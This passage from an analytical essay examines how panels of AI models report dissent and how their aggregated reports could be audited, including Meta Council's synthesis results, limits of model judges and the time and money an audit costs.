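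DELPHISTAR leaves out two proposals that would have helped an auditor, because too few panelists supported them. Only 61 percent wanted authors to state whether the dataset was available, and 73 percent wanted them to explain how they had handled refusals and dropouts. Authors can therefore follow DELPHISTAR by describing how they treated dissent, without giving readers the original answers they would need to check that description.

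### Systems that print dissent

Some designers of model panels already make disagreement part of the output. *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes one such panel, called Meta Council. (David Liu is an independent researcher, not the Liu who tested juries of models on mathematics.) One model plays several experts, who answer separately. A synthesiser then writes a decision document with a section on dissenting views that names each dissenter and gives its weight and stated confidence.

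Experiments by Tsuchiya and colleagues, which Liu cites, give one reason for printing dissent. People relied too much on panels of AI advisers that largely agreed, and a single dissent helped them judge better when to rely on the advice.

It is less clear that Meta Council prints real dissent. It instructs every expert to list points on which another reasonable expert might disagree with their recommendation. Even if all five experts approve the ibuprofen, the document can contain five objections to it. Those objections may be useful, but they aren't positions that a minority of the panel held. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 4.4 to 5.0 of the five experts raised such points, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A gap that large probably reflects how the two models follow the instruction more than how divided their panels were.

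Liu ran more than 450 tests, but they mostly scored the final answers. The system's only measure of whether dissent was correct stayed near zero in every experiment. Liu says this is because free-text arguments are hard to score against multiple-choice answers, and calls better measures of dissent "an open methodological challenge". No human evaluated the documents. The results also don't show how much of the experts' dissent reached the printed section, though this would be easy to check because each expert lists its dissenting points in a separate field.

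The comparison with a plain vote is mixed. Liu tested Qwen on three sets of 20 questions:

| Questions | Most confident expert | Majority vote | Meta Council's synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 10 right | 16 right | 15 right |
| Law | 15 right | 11 right | 10 right |
| Software engineering | 16 right | 15 right | 10 right |

When Liu repeated the mixed questions with five different selections of experts, the synthesis averaged 79 percent and the vote averaged 74 percent. The synthesis therefore has no clear advantage over a vote on questions with a single right answer. It did better on open questions, but the score there measured how closely its wording resembled a reference answer.

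The document's overall confidence score is also doubtful. In all of Liu's published comparisons that include this score, the synthesis averaged 0.50, whether it answered 50 percent or 75 percent of the questions correctly. The score therefore looks more like a default value than an assessment of the panel. Meta Council is evidence that a system can print attributed dissent, but it does not yet show that readers can trust what is printed.

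*ProofAgent Harness* (2026) describes a more modest design for panels of models that score the behaviour of AI agents. The system subtracts the lowest score from the highest, and if the gap exceeds a threshold, the panel can reconsider in a Delphi round or a debate. Any remaining disagreement goes into the audit record. The gap is a sensible way to decide which cases need a second look, but, like an envelope, it doesn't show how many panellists are on each side.

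*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) provides evidence about the panel more than about the report. In 120 simulated deliberations on two policy questions, assigning different models to different value perspectives significantly reduced artificial agreement. This gives an aggregator more disagreement to report but doesn't show that the aggregator will report it well. The system also weights answers by how coherently each model represents its perspective. Its designers note that a difference between the weighted and unweighted results is itself informative, which is a good reason to publish both.

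### Objections to auditing

An audit of this size will probably need a model to do some of the marking, and that model may share the aggregator's faults. If the aggregator summarises a warning about kidney injury as "may want to take a little care", a similar model may mark the summary accurate. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines errors in papers by AI research agents, points out that most evidence on model judges comes from rating the quality of short texts, which is a different task from checking whether a long report's statements are supported. Its researchers therefore had a second judge regrade a sample. They also cite work suggesting that a reviewer from another model family can catch errors that a same-model reviewer misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

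Using a different model is therefore a partial remedy, and people should check a random sample of its marks. The auditor can also use these checks to correct the result. For example, if the model marks a fifth of the lost or distorted claims as accurate and makes no other mistakes, a measured retention rate of 55 percent means a true rate of about 44 percent.

A simple program can do some checks without interpreting any arguments, such as whether "two of three models" matches the saved votes or whether the word "diuretic" appears in the report. He et al. think their classifier succeeded where GPT-4o failed because it relied mainly on how the panellists behaved in the debate and less on the meaning of what they wrote.

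A report that includes every dissent can bury the useful ones, especially with large panels, where stray errors are common. The number of dissents may still be manageable. The 419 lone points in Wu and colleagues' study come to about four per question, although that counts only points the benchmark was designed to detect. An aggregator can also keep a high retention rate without giving every claim equal prominence, by putting the dissents that would change the user's decision at the top and listing the rest below. But it may rank an important warning last, so the auditor should record where each planted dissent appears as well as whether it appears.

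An audit costs much less if the auditor reuses the panel's saved answers. In the invented example, testing three aggregators with five orders of the answers to each of the 30 questions would require 450 reports. In Liu's tests with Claude Opus 4.6, a question cost about $1.51 when the system picked the most confident expert's answer and $1.59 when it wrote a synthesis, so the synthesis added about 8 cents. At those prices, 450 reports would cost about $35 with saved answers and over $700 if the whole panel had to answer again for each report.

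People's time is the larger expense. At two minutes per claim, one person would need 14 hours to mark all 420 claims in a single set of 30 reports, and 210 hours for all 15 sets. As a practical compromise, people could mark one set in full and a model could mark the others, with spot checks. The company would have to repeat the audit after any major change to the aggregator or its instructions, but not for every user's question. Saving the first answers and printing a counted split take little enough work to do for every question.
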